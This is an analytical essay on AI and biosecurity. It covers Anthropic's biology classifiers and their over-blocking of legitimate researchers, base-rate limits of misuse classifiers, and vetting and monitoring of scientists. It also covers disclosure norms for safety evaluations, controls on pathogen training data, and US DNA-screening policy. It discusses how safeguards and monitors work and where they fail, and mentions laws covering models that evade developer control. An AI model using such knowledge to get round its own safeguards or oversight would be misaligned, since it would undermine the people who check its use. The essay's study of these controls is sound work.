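Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a broad classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a weapon. A more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and Anthropic preferred to release the model to users outside biology in the meantime. The system passed blocked queries to a less capable Opus model, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback.

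pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a quick backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions on subjects including biology and chemistry. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, so it was withholding the model from some of the people to whom it had advertised it.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules that define which biology is off limits, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology, toxicology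 and molecular design remained barred. The bar on molecular design left the model unsuitable for professional biology or drug development.

The 85% figure measures how often the classifier fires, so it doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new version misses. It also covers only what Anthropic counts as false positives, where the classifier fires on content outside the restricted topics, such as a question about a blood test. Blocking a vaccine researcher's innocent question about a virus doesn't count, because the classifier is designed to block such questions. The August revision therefore helped patients and students far more than virologists.

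Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted places for researchers worldwide. Biologists had been the main group in the company's earlier support programme, but they and chemists would still be limited to Opus models.

Users can also trigger a block without asking anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. To discourage organised attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before the model answers. It justifies the charge partly by saying that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but an innocent virologist may be charged for a refusal that those rates don't count as a false positive.

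The fallback lowers the quality of the help but doesn't necessarily withhold it. By August, blocked biology requests were going to Opus 5, the model that drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 has less biological ability than Fable 5, so it can't help an attacker as much. This is a sensible way to reduce the harm from a classifier's mistakes, but it depends on Opus 5 not being capable enough to give dangerous help.

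### One query in a million

Even a very accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms if malicious requests are rare. Suppose that one query in a million is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of malicious queries and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Out of a million queries:

true alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms: 999,999 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

There are about 10,000 false alarms for each true one. At five minutes per alarm, an investigator would need more than 20 working weeks to find one malicious query. The real proportion of malicious queries is unknown but surely small.

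Catching more malicious queries hardly improves the ratio of false alarms to true ones. Even a classifier that caught all of them would raise 10,000 false alarms for each true one. Reducing errors on innocent queries helps more. If an improvement like the one in August cut those errors by 85%, from 1% to 0.15%, there would be about 1,500 false alarms for each true one.

If a second classifier with the same accuracy checked every flagged query, and its errors were independent of the first one's, the ratio would fall to about 100 to one. In biology the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because if the first classifier wrongly flagged a vaccine researcher's question, the second would flag it for the same reason.

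Information about the user can change the ratio much more, because it changes how common malicious queries are in the group under examination. Suppose that one request in 35 from some suspicious set of accounts deserved attention. The same classifier would then raise nearly three true alarms for every false one:

true alarms: (1/35) × 0.99 ≈ 0.028

false alarms: (34/35) × 0.01 ≈ 0.010

This supports Anthropic's conclusion that it needs information about accounts and institutions in addition to a classifier. By the same reasoning, if a company can identify a group of users among whom malicious requests are even rarer than usual, it has less reason to block those users.

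The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the company responds. Sending a student's question to a slightly weaker model does little harm, so a company can tolerate thousands of such errors, but it would be indefensible to ban an account or report someone to the authorities on the same evidence.

### Vetting the scientist

To judge a researcher's purpose, laboratories rely on hiring, training and review by people who know the project. They have never tried to infer it from a single question. The University of Vermont, for example, has a biosafety committee and convenes a separate review body when a project appears to be dual-use research of concern. These reviewers can ask who is paying for the work and where it will take place.

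*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes using this existing system to control access to AI. The name comes from the "know your customer" checks that banks use against money laundering. A research institution would vouch for a scientist's identity and take responsibility for them, and the AI provider would screen the model's outputs and look for suspicious patterns over time. Monitoring is needed to detect someone who passes the identity check but gradually turns to misuse, though without that check it couldn't reveal who was behind an account.

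AI companies had already begun to work this way. In 2025 Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking their organisations' legitimacy and information security. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks anything associated with weaponisation. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

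OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to provide a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The institution must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk and a named person who oversees access, and it must notify OpenAI of any suspected misuse within 24 hours. These conditions on the institution address the danger that a properly employed scientist decides to cause harm, which identity checks miss. The FBI concluded that such a scientist mailed the 2001 anthrax letters.

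Anthropic built its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, explains that vetted users get Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but safeguards suited to professional research. At first, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, researchers could apply for its successor, Mythos 5.2, about five months after Fable 5 launched with biology blocked.

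Access programmes are a better answer to the base-rate problem than finer classifiers, but the September cases expose a weakness in them. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution and other projects had state support, so an ordinary credential check might well have approved these people. Institutional vetting can screen out impostors, but it can't be used to distinguish a defensive programme from an offensive one if the state that runs the institution also runs the weapons programme.

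Someone therefore has to judge the institution and its government too. A company's regional restrictions do this crudely, excluding many scientists who do ordinary work in restricted countries. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies were making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Involving the US government brings in a public authority and better intelligence, but it gives foreign scientists no say.

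Monitoring after approval raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It is also introducing a system that keeps business customers' records on their own infrastructure. Automated checks still run, but by default the customer carries out any human review. That should work when one employee misuses a model against the institution's wishes, but it would offer much less protection if the institution's leaders had ordered the work.

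## What is published and what is withheld

When Anthropic described possible misuse of its models in September 2026, it did not name the countries or institutions involved. The New York Times had withheld the dangerous details of the chatbot transcripts it reported that April. Biosecurity specialists have argued about such choices for decades, and they brought the argument into AI, where researchers are used to publishing their methods and code. Outsiders find it hard to trust a safety test they can't examine, but a full description of the test may help an attacker.

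### Information as a hazard

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argued that information was overtaking physical materials as the main security concern in biology, while most controls still applied to materials. Restricting access to a virus doesn't contain information about it that has already been published.

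An attention hazard is a risk from drawing attention to a harmful possibility, even without new technical detail. Lewis and colleagues give the example of Japan, which took the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and began its own programme. They also write that, decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start one.

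Most governments leave research open by default. Since 1985 US policy has been to keep the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and the German constitution protects freedom of research. Governments make exceptions through security classification or export control, both of which critics consider a poor fit for biology. Deciding what should count as an exception is also hard, because a harmless-looking paper on how a common drug works might help someone make it ineffective.

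How hazardous a fact is depends on who might use it. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, publishing something easy to discover does little harm, because they probably know it already. But if there are many unskilled attackers, publishing the same fact may give most of them something they could not have discovered alone. Much of the worry about chatbots concerns unskilled attackers, which is a reason to be more cautious about simple information than arms-control specialists were used to being.

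### Mousepox, bird flu and botulinum toxin

In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published a surprising result. They had added a gene to the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised fears that someone could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine. The Australian government judged it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics thought the paper could only do harm. A second group at the same institution said the result was predictable and that nobody should have done the experiment. Other experts were grateful, because the paper showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

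The dispute over the H5N1 experiments of 2011 began after the work was done but before it was published. One of the two teams had already presented its work at a conference when a US advisory board recommended that neither paper be published. Opponents of publication feared that the sequences would make a dangerous strain easier to create. Supporters replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds, since 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections since 2003 had died. Scientists paused this kind of research while governments and the World Health Organization held meetings. Both papers eventually appeared, but by then the dispute had publicized which experiment alarmed specialists.

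In the third case, from 2013, scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They chose to withhold its genetic sequence until someone developed a treatment, and the journal agreed. But few other groups could work on a treatment without the sequence. The secrecy also made the threat look worse than it was until other laboratories received samples and found that the toxin was less unusual than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

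Nobody in the three cases decided what to publish before the experiment was done. Lewis and colleagues therefore proposed, first, that scientists and funders try to predict which projects will produce hazardous information while they can still change the plan. They suggested asking how much a result would add to what is already available, and how many other pieces of information an attacker would still need. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of working out each missing piece. If three pieces are missing, the chance of finding them all is 0.1%, and publishing one raises it to 1%. If only one is missing, publishing it raises the chance from 10% to 100%.

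Their second proposal was to spell out who would gain from the information, and how much. The worst plausible outcome of publishing the botulinum sequence was a new weapon of terror, while for the mousepox work it was a smallpox epidemic that vaccines couldn't stop. The lesser danger of the botulinum sequence favoured at least limited disclosure, but the case for publishing the mousepox work had to be much stronger.

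The third was to disclose information in the way that most disadvantages attackers relative to everyone else. A scientist might share data only with people whose identity has been verified, or report a discovery without pointing out how to misuse it. Lewis and colleagues also mentioned relying on professional jargon, but doubted that this would keep working as science became more accessible. Jargon offers much less protection now that a chatbot can explain a specialist paper in plain words.

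### When anyone can publish

Even careful people can produce a bad result if each of them decides alone. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, refers to this as the unilateralist's curse, where a single actor can bring about something that the rest of the community doesn't want. Suppose ten laboratories discover the same dangerous fact, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is

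1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

If ten laboratories know a fact that should be withheld, and each judges this correctly nine times out of ten, the fact still gets out about two times in three, because the most optimistic laboratory can publish it alone. If six of them had to agree before anyone published, the chance would fall to about one in 7,000. Both figures assume independent judgements, and scientists trained in the same field may well share a blind spot.

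A rule that let any one laboratory veto publication would suppress too many useful findings. If ten laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a useful finding dangerous, at least one would veto it about two times in three. The unilateralist's curse, which is the tendency for too much to be published when any one laboratory can publish alone, is therefore more a reason for laboratories to decide together than a reason for secrecy.

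Millett wrote about flaws in the software that screens DNA orders. People who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker a deadline and then publish, and the US cybersecurity agency may publish after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline puts useful pressure on a company that can fix its product. Millett argues that a deadline may be inappropriate for a biological gap, which might take much longer to close or have no fix at all. Weaknesses in AI models fall somewhere between the two, because a company can retrain a model on its own servers but can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

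### Why outsiders need to see the evidence

Machine learning researchers have different habits. Many post papers before peer review, and the field's conferences have widely adopted checklists that require authors to describe their data, code and experiments clearly. In *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, Smith and Sandbrink (2022) warned that such habits could also spread tools for engineering pathogens. They cited an analysis in which only 68% of preprint servers screened papers at all before posting them, so a check at a journal may come too late. They suggested repositories with controlled access, and interfaces that let people use a model without downloading it, like the one OpenAI provided for GPT-3.

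Openness also has a safety purpose in AI, because the company that wants to sell a model usually chooses the tests, runs them and writes the report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, compare this with other industries where companies tested their own products. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. McCaslin and colleagues don't accuse AI companies of anything similar. But if a company can withhold details for security reasons, readers can't tell whether it left something out because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

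### The Forum's three tiers

The big developers' joint body set out its own answer in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It sorts the contents of a safety evaluation by who should see them:

| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Public | Research question and field; outline of the methods; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
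| Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results\*; techniques used to improve the model's performance\* |
| Private | Specific weaknesses of a model\*; details of training data; private question sets |

Trusted networks include government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. Private information goes only to those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency. Details of a weakness can move to a wider tier once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This period resembles the software deadline Millett criticised, but is much longer.

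An asterisk means that the right tier may depend on the result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer may publish little more than an overall risk level. Some of the experts consulted wanted more openness than usual when a company claims that its model lacks an ability, since the details of a failed attempt are less likely to help anyone do harm. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that developers would publish less about their models as the models became more dangerous. The leading developers already treat their best models as having reached a biological threshold.

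The Forum also recommends that detailed methods for uplift studies stay within trusted networks or remain private. Yet it helped to fund Active Site's laboratory trial, whose organisers registered their main measure in advance and published their design and results. Because the tasks were harmless, publication revealed little sensitive information. An uplift study in which people plan an attack is more sensitive, but the danger is still mainly in the tasks and answers. To judge the result, readers need to know how many people took part, how the organisers assigned them, what the comparison group could use and how graders awarded points. These details are seldom hazardous. Marcus could dispute OpenAI's statistics in 2024 because OpenAI had published enough of them. Outsiders could not do the same for Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4, because the system card left out the scoring scale.

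### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a checklist for what a developer should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues, who work at organisations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, drafted it and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance** (three criteria): which threat model the test informs, what score would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer.
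- **Test construction and grading** (nine): the number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how well the graders agreed.
- **Elicitation** (three): which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and what they did to get its best performance.
- **Model performance** (three): average or best scores, the uncertainty around them, and results under other conditions.
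- **Baseline** (five): how human experts did and under what conditions, or a reason for leaving them out and another point of comparison.
- **Interpretation** (five): the conclusion about risk, what evidence would have changed it, a forecast for the coming months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any serious disagreement among them.

A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each where it meets only a stated minimum. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report adequate for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. The score covers only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for describing a poor test perfectly, or no marks despite running an excellent one. The first version of the criteria doesn't properly cover red-teaming or uplift studies, although an appendix offers preliminary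 advice on uplift.

Developers may leave out sensitive details without losing points if they share the details with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. This is the main improvement on the Forum's tiers, which let a company share details with a trusted network without the public learning what its members concluded. With third-party attestation, readers at least know that someone outside the company has seen the missing details.

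The value of an attestation depends on what the third party did. An official who confirms receiving a document has established very little. In the botulinum case, outsiders found the mistake only when they had samples and could run the tests themselves. An institute would likewise need access to the model, the questions and the graders' notes, and enough specialists to use them. The American institute has had trouble hiring.

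Despite their different purposes, both schemes call for example questions, with dangerous parts blacked out, and a frank account of limitations. They differ most over elicitation. STREAM requires a detailed public description of it wherever that is safe, because a low score means little if the testers didn't try hard. The Frontier Model Forum puts these details in its middle tier, but acknowledges in a footnote that many experts wanted them public and that it couldn't reach a consensus. Its compromise is to publish the amount of effort, for example in hours, but withhold the techniques. Readers would then know how long the testers spent on the model but couldn't judge how well they used the time.

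### How three system cards scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. All three were published before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to meet the standard.

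At least one of the three reports partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight. No report met the remaining seven, even partly. These figures use the best result for each criterion across all three reports, and individual evaluations met fewer. The best evaluation in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met five of 19.

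The gaps could mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on an early version of the virology test VCT, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct choice per question. SecureBio ran both models in the harder format it recommends, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. It published that format only after OpenAI's report. The Gemini report compared its model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken the harder version of VCT. Filling these gaps would not have revealed anything dangerous. OpenAI's report named the format but didn't explain how it might affect the scores, and Google could have copied the experts' scores from published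 papers.

Security concerns can't explain most of the other omissions either. No report included an example question, although all three companies belong to the Forum, which puts redacted examples in its public tier. None of the companies stated clearly what combination of results would have changed its conclusion about risk. Fear of helping attackers better explains the missing details on elicitation, but the companies could have asked a third party to vouch for those.

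All three graders had helped write STREAM. They accept that reasonable people could score some items differently. Two of them assessed most evaluations separately before the group settled disagreements, and they invited each company to object.

No later STREAM scoring seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the standard has only one set of results, on models that are now a year and a half old. Other groups have compared reporting in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covered eight companies, including Chinese developers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposed a looser format, meant to combine evaluation results with information about the benchmarks, and used it to audit public reporting. Neither shows how the successors to o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would do on STREAM's 28 criteria.

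Outside testers now publish some of the detail themselves. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. It thanked OpenAI for the access and published its full scores and methods on its own website. An outside tester that can publish unfavorable results is a better check than one that reports only to the developer, provided that the developer continues to give it access.

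### The argument among biosecurity specialists

Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much secrecy their work needs. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects the views of 11 mid-career and senior experts from government, foundations, universities and companies. The editors chose whom to ask, so the number of experts on each side is weak evidence of how common each view is in the field, but anonymity let the experts criticise their colleagues.

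One expert worries most about attention hazards, and points out that in the early 1940s the possibility of an atomic bomb was itself among the most closely guarded secrets. This expert would share threat models, examples and even some broad categories only with the people who need them, and does not want biosecurity to become a popular movement. A second is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it. A third asks whether the listener has the power to act on the information and can be discreet, and thinks hard before sharing if the answer to either is no.

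Others thought secrecy was already doing more harm than the leaks it prevents would. A newcomer had found it "surprisingly difficult even to define the problem" because nobody would describe it. Another expert complained that a few people had gained a great deal of influence through information that others couldn't check. This expert thought these people made too many mistakes in the reasoning that could be checked to deserve that much trust, and that threat models therefore probably contained serious errors that nobody could correct. Secrecy also affects companies that sell made-to-order DNA. Their staff have to decide which orders are dangerous, but the government won't give them all the sequences it is worried about.

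People who favor openness mostly want to discuss which threats are plausible, how likely they are and what might stop them, and few would publish a recipe. Those who favor caution fear that even this discussion could inspire an attacker. One expert argued that an accurate account of the cost, delay and likely failure would deter a lone attacker better, whereas an exciting story might attract one. Another thought that mentioning a theoretical possibility does little harm, since people skilled enough to use it will have read the literature and others can't use it. The claim that unskilled people can't use it is weaker now that novices with chatbots do much better on written virology questions.

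The dispute is hard to settle with evidence because nobody can count the attacks that withholding information has prevented. Both sides could cite al-Qaeda's anthrax project in support. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, uses it to argue for caution because the group's deputy leader had drawn on Western scientific journals. According to Lewis and colleagues, American alarm about bioterrorism prompted the project, in which case withholding technical papers might not have prevented it. The group built a basic laboratory and began to grow bacteria, but the planned attack never happened, so the published papers were evidently not enough by themselves.

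The Meselson Center's remedy is to decide case by case. Researchers fill in a short form before they submit a proposal, and projects with no apparent hazard can proceed immediately. The rest get a fuller assessment within eight weeks of starting, and researchers assess every project again at the end. Reviewers rate the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, then use a five-by-five grid to assign a risk group. The result may be to publish freely, to leave out some methods or data or, in rare cases, to stop the project. Managers and an independent review body check the researchers' answers.

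The framework puts into practice Lewis and colleagues' first proposal, to consider the hazard before the work is done. Independent review also makes it less likely that one optimistic researcher decides alone. But the scores are judgements, and a grid can make a guess look like a measurement. The framework also relies heavily on institutions regulating themselves, so an AI company that adopted it would still need someone outside the company to judge whether it had called a result hazardous because it was dangerous or because it was inconvenient.

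### Tiers for training data

The newest proposals would control the data used to train AI models, mainly biological models rather than chatbots. Some developers have chosen to leave out data on viruses, and two of the resulting models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses. But the data is still online. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that when some of them trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, its predictions about such viruses improved. Leaving data out therefore offers limited protection if anyone can download both the model and the missing data.

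They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the levels in the two systems don't correspond:

| Level | Data covered |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data; no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
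| BDL-2 | Data on traits, such as the range of hosts, of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits, such as transmissibility, of viruses likely to infect humans |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains |

Controls would become stricter at each level. Researchers using the most sensitive data would send their code to a "trusted research environment", a secure system that releases results only after they have been checked. Medical researchers in England already study patient records this way. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside the system. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can handle the training of a large AI model.

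The scheme is aimed at new data because data that is already public can't be recalled. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of its designers, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to the data but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), they endorsed the general idea of data controls and appealed for harmful uses to be prevented. They did so after a conference marking the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, the meeting where scientists agreed on guidelines for early genetic engineering. Their endorsement of the general idea doesn't necessarily mean they support the scheme's five levels.

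Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their scheme, which assumes that a model needs data on what a virus does, as well as its sequence, to learn the most dangerous abilities. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If larger models can do the same for transmissibility, the strictest controls would apply to the wrong data, and the scheme would need revision. The researchers call the levels hypotheses to be tested, and suggest training models with and without particular kinds of data to see what each contributes.

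Access controls have drawbacks even when they cover the right data. Smith and Sandbrink noted that scientists had criticised an existing system for human genetic data as needlessly difficult to use. Judging applicants by their institution's track record can also shut out good researchers at less famous places. American policy writers are pushing for data that is easier to use. Holko, Wilbanks and Howell (2026), in *AI-Ready Biodata Is America's Next Strategic Infrastructure*, describe the country's biological data as fragmented, underfunded and insecure. Data can be made easier to use while access remains controlled. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, presents managed access as a way to connect data now held in silos, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect common standards to improve the data that legitimate scientists train models on.

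An outbreak would be the hardest test of these controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic critique from the University of Virginia, argues that much of the early research on the new coronavirus might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using the research that followed before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The BDL proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but an expert panel would have had to recognise one in January, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread. A delay would have held back people developing a treatment, as with botulinum toxin.

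The rule could instead keep data on any newly emerging human virus open until a panel decided to restrict it. Vaccine makers would then lose no time, but the data would already be on the internet when the panel met, so the panel could restrict only what scientists had not yet published.

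## Competition and cooperation for policy attention

Concern about AI may have brought biosecurity laws and funding that specialists had failed to get for years. It may also have drawn attention away from more likely dangers. Nobody measures attention directly, so the evidence has to come from budgets, staff numbers, the text of laws and orders, and what officials and funders say they have added or dropped.

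To show that AI displaced something else, a critic has to identify a budget line, job or legal provision that was cut because work on AI grew. Comparing the money one programme lost with the money another gained can't establish this, but it does limit how much could have moved between them. If a government cuts public health by $1 billion in the year that it adds $10 million for testing AI models, at most 1% of the cut could have gone to the testing.

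### How DNA screening reached federal policy

Specialists wanted DNA synthesis screening long before anyone worried about chatbots, which makes it the best test of whether AI helped. A company that makes DNA to order compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks that the customer is legitimate. According to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an analysis from Georgetown University, experts had been recommending mandatory screening for nearly two decades when the White House put it into an executive order on AI in October 2023. These are the main steps before and since:

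| Date | Document | Subject | Effect on screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Health department guidance | DNA synthesis | Voluntary standards for suppliers |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order | AI | Federal research money to depend on buying from suppliers that screen |
| April 2024 | White House framework | DNA synthesis | Sets out what those suppliers must do |
| January 2025 | President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order | AI | Framework loses the order behind it |
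| May 2025 | Executive order | Safety of biological research | Framework to be revised or replaced within 90 days |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | AI | Calls for enforcement |
| January 2026 | Senate bill | DNA synthesis | Would cover every supplier selling in the US |
| November 2026 | White House policy | DNA synthesis | Certified suppliers and penalties, for federally funded buyers |

DNA synthesis screening was voluntary for 13 years, then became a condition of funding within months of the AI order, so AI very probably sped up the change. The order also created work for biosecurity specialists. It directed the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies, which published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in 2025. According to HDIAC, a defence information centre, NIST signed a two-year agreement with a non-profit synthetic biology consortium to develop screening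 tools.

But including the DNA framework in an AI order exposed it to the politics of AI. After the order was revoked, biosecurity groups had to defend the framework in a public consultation on AI policy. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the new administration to "preserve and reaffirm" it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, asked for a stronger version in its *Public comment response to RFI*. A later order, on laboratory research rather than AI, gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service, but they took 18 months.

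The AI Action Plan kept the subject on the policy agenda in the meantime. NTI (2025) noted that the plan called for enforcement and acknowledged that voluntary compliance would not be enough. Under the policy of November 2026, a researcher who commits a violation can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*. NIST must write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the suppliers, all "subject to the availability of funding". Privately funded laboratories remain outside the policy, and a later president can change it.

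Specialists gave the new US rules on synthetic DNA a qualified welcome. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, reports that Esvelt was pleased the government had at least begun to act, though he thought some of the wording was vague. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would extend screening to everyone who supplies synthetic DNA to people in the United States. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages. August Pfluger introduced a House version on 31 August, according to Targeted News Service. The Senate text justifies screening by citing cheaper and better DNA synthesis and competition with foreign adversaries, without mentioning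 AI.

Concern about AI helped to get screening into federal policy, but supporters of screening no longer depend on that concern to make their case. The heads of the major AI companies and AI sceptics were among the signatories of a June 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. They call the evidence on present-day risk "genuinely mixed" and write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes support for screening to bipartisan worry about national security, backing from the DNA industry and a series of biosecurity incidents.

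### Who pays for the rule

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* points out that screening puts the duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models. An AI executive who signs the letter is therefore asking for a safeguard against AI misuse that another industry will run. The safeguard can still be a good one, because a physical chokepoint works whichever model an attacker used. But since it is easier to support a rule that applies to someone else, the signature is weaker evidence of a company's commitment than a restriction on its own product would be.

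The DNA industry has its own reasons to support mandatory screening. Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute explains in *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that companies which screen carefully bear costs that careless competitors avoid. A mandate would make those competitors pay too, and would shut out foreign suppliers that refuse to screen. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the risks. The large suppliers' support shows that they find the proposed rules acceptable, but not that the rules are strict enough.

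### Europe and California

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also covers biological risk. The code gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

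California's SB 53, signed that September, requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

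Both texts include biological risk and loss of control, which is evidence that legislators could pay attention to both. Neither text shows which risk persuaded them to act.

### Money and access

The organisations that test AI models have gained. SecureBio's AI team tripled in a year, Signature Science won an agreement worth up to $3 million, and specialists now see models before the public does. Lobbying has also begun to cross between the fields. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, used its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) to urge Congress to write DNA screening into law and prevent "policy whiplash between administrations". In the other direction, NTI asked Congress for steady annual funding for NIST's AI centre, as did CSIS, a Washington think tank, in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

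At least one funder of Active Site's trial, the pandemic-prevention charity Sentinel Bio, has kept up its older programme on DNA security. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 that include screening by more than 80% of suppliers. It also aims for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while ordinary customers can still get DNA cheaply and easily.

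Götting of SecureBio and Torres and Kleinman of Active Site all left work that would help against a natural pandemic, and they now test AI models. This is documented displacement of staff, but of only three people, and someone else may have taken over their earlier work. No count exists of how many others have made the same move.

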